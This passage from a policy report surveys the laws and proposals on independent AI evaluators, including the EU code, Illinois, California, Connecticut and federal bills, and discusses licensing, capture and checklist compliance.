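Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which a conclusion holds and to withdraw it automatically when those conditions no longer apply. If METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol had applied only as long as the model was unchanged, it would have lapsed for ChatGPT's paying users in August, when OpenAI gave them an updated model under the same name.

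### What the law requires

LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. Existing rules mostly require less. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions and found self-assessment in 90 of them. Only 30 allowed for an independent third party, and some of those let the company choose self-assessment instead. Compulsory independent review often came from older rules. For instance, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates requires licensed financial institutions to have outside experts review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year.

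The table covers the main rules and proposals in Europe and the United States. The American entries come from the November 2026 review by Kalkar and colleagues.

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Must developers use outside evaluators? | Who decides whether an evaluator is good enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Signatories must, with exceptions | The company makes the first choice |
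| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July; audits begin in 2028 | Yes, every year for large frontier developers | The developer hires a qualified professional |
| California SB 813 | Passed in September; evaluators must get their designation by 2028 | No | A state agency |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed in May; sets up a pilot | Unclear | The state, which can pick up to five organisations |
| Federal FRONTIER AI Act | Proposed | Yes, every six months for large frontier developers | The Commerce Department, through licences |

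The EU code exempts companies from outside evaluation if they searched early and found nobody qualified. But the more a company demands of an evaluator, the more easily it can conclude that nobody qualifies and release the model without outside evaluation. Readers should therefore ask how many evaluators applied and why the company rejected them.

The EU is still working out what should make an evaluator "qualified". The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop its AI Office held on evaluators' skills and independence. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* reports that the Commission has also committed to fund an EU evaluation capacity by 2027. That could make it harder for companies to say they found no qualified evaluator.

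Illinois requires audits but lets the developer choose the auditor, while California will vet evaluators but doesn't require developers to use one. A second California bill, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. A developer could meet the Illinois requirement by hiring an evaluator that California had approved, which would probably be the best combination available under the laws passed so far.

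Illinois does not yet require any developer to undergo an audit, so a company that describes an evaluation from 2026 as an "independent audit" is using its own definition.

### Who would license evaluators, and who might capture the licence

To earn California's designation, an evaluator must show "expertise, independence, and documented methods". Other proposals go further. Brundage and colleagues want certificates at several levels, with endorsements for specialties, and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke them. The nonprofit would be modeled on the body that oversees the auditors of US listed companies, and the government would have the final say on its standards. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes one institution to accredit and fund evaluators.

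Accreditation shows that a firm can do good work, but not that it did so in a particular case. To check that, the licensing body would have to inspect finished evaluations. It could repeat the firm's tests and plant flaws to see whether the firm finds them. A firm that kept missing them could lose its licence even if its paperwork was perfect.

A licence should also cover only specified kinds of testing. *CHAI Assurance Resource Provider Manual* (Hill, 2025) describes the Coalition for Health AI's certification scheme for laboratories that test medical AI. A certified laboratory can put the coalition's logo only on reports about testing that its accreditation covers. An equivalent rule for frontier AI would stop an evaluator accredited in biology from putting the accreditor's logo on a report about deception.

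Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding in a similar way. The evaluator would record the version it tested, the permitted uses, the expected users, the controls in place and whatever it left out. The finding would not apply to a new version or a different setting. They give the example of a model that one organisation uses to draft emails and another uses to screen job applicants. The screening may need an independent evaluation even if the email drafting does not, and a clean result for email drafting would not be evidence about the screening.

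These schemes could themselves be captured. If a licence required experience with unreleased models, developers would decide who could qualify, because they choose who tests those models. Evaluators already working with the leading companies would have an advantage and could also help write the criteria. Kalkar and colleagues worry that evaluators working inside frontier companies will make it seem normal for developers to set the terms. They want lawmakers to consider hospitals, schools and employers that use AI as well as the companies that build it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

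Adan and colleagues warn that more organisations could take part in evaluations without gaining any control over them. They argue that access should come with control over priorities, methods, publication and whether the work continues. A licensing body could apply this by asking whether an evaluator can repeat its own test next year without the developer's permission, which few evaluators of unreleased models could do today.

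### Does a checklist invite empty compliance?

An evaluator can meet every requirement on a checklist and still do poor work, and a company can then cite the completed checklist. Brundage and colleagues list the danger of a "checkbox exercise" among the most urgent problems for AI auditing. Bak-Coleman found cases that support this concern, in which the answers on the forms were correct but left out relevant jobs.

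The pollution audits in Gujarat are stronger evidence, because the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with actual pollution levels. Certification, workload limits and compulsory rotation had achieved little there until someone repeated a random sample of the readings and the auditors stopped depending on the plants for their income.

There is less evidence of this kind for AI. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed existing resources for evaluating AI and found that few come with evidence that they are usable or effective in practice. AEF-1's questions are sensible, but that alone doesn't show that it makes evaluations better.

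Still, readers would be worse off without the checklist. Critics could compare METR's "No" with its other disclosures only because METR had published the form.

The AI Evaluator Forum could copy the Gujarat system's random checks, which are the cheapest part to copy. It could pick one in five completed checklists at random and ask both the evaluator and the developer for the contract, access logs and staff declarations behind the answers. An evaluator that files five checklists a year would have a 67 percent chance of at least one check that year. Because the forum's members would otherwise be checking each other, an outsider should choose the sample and read the documents. These checks would expose false answers about access dates or payments. To catch job talks and recent employers, the forum would also have to change its questions, for example by asking about employers in the previous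 four years and any job offer under discussion.
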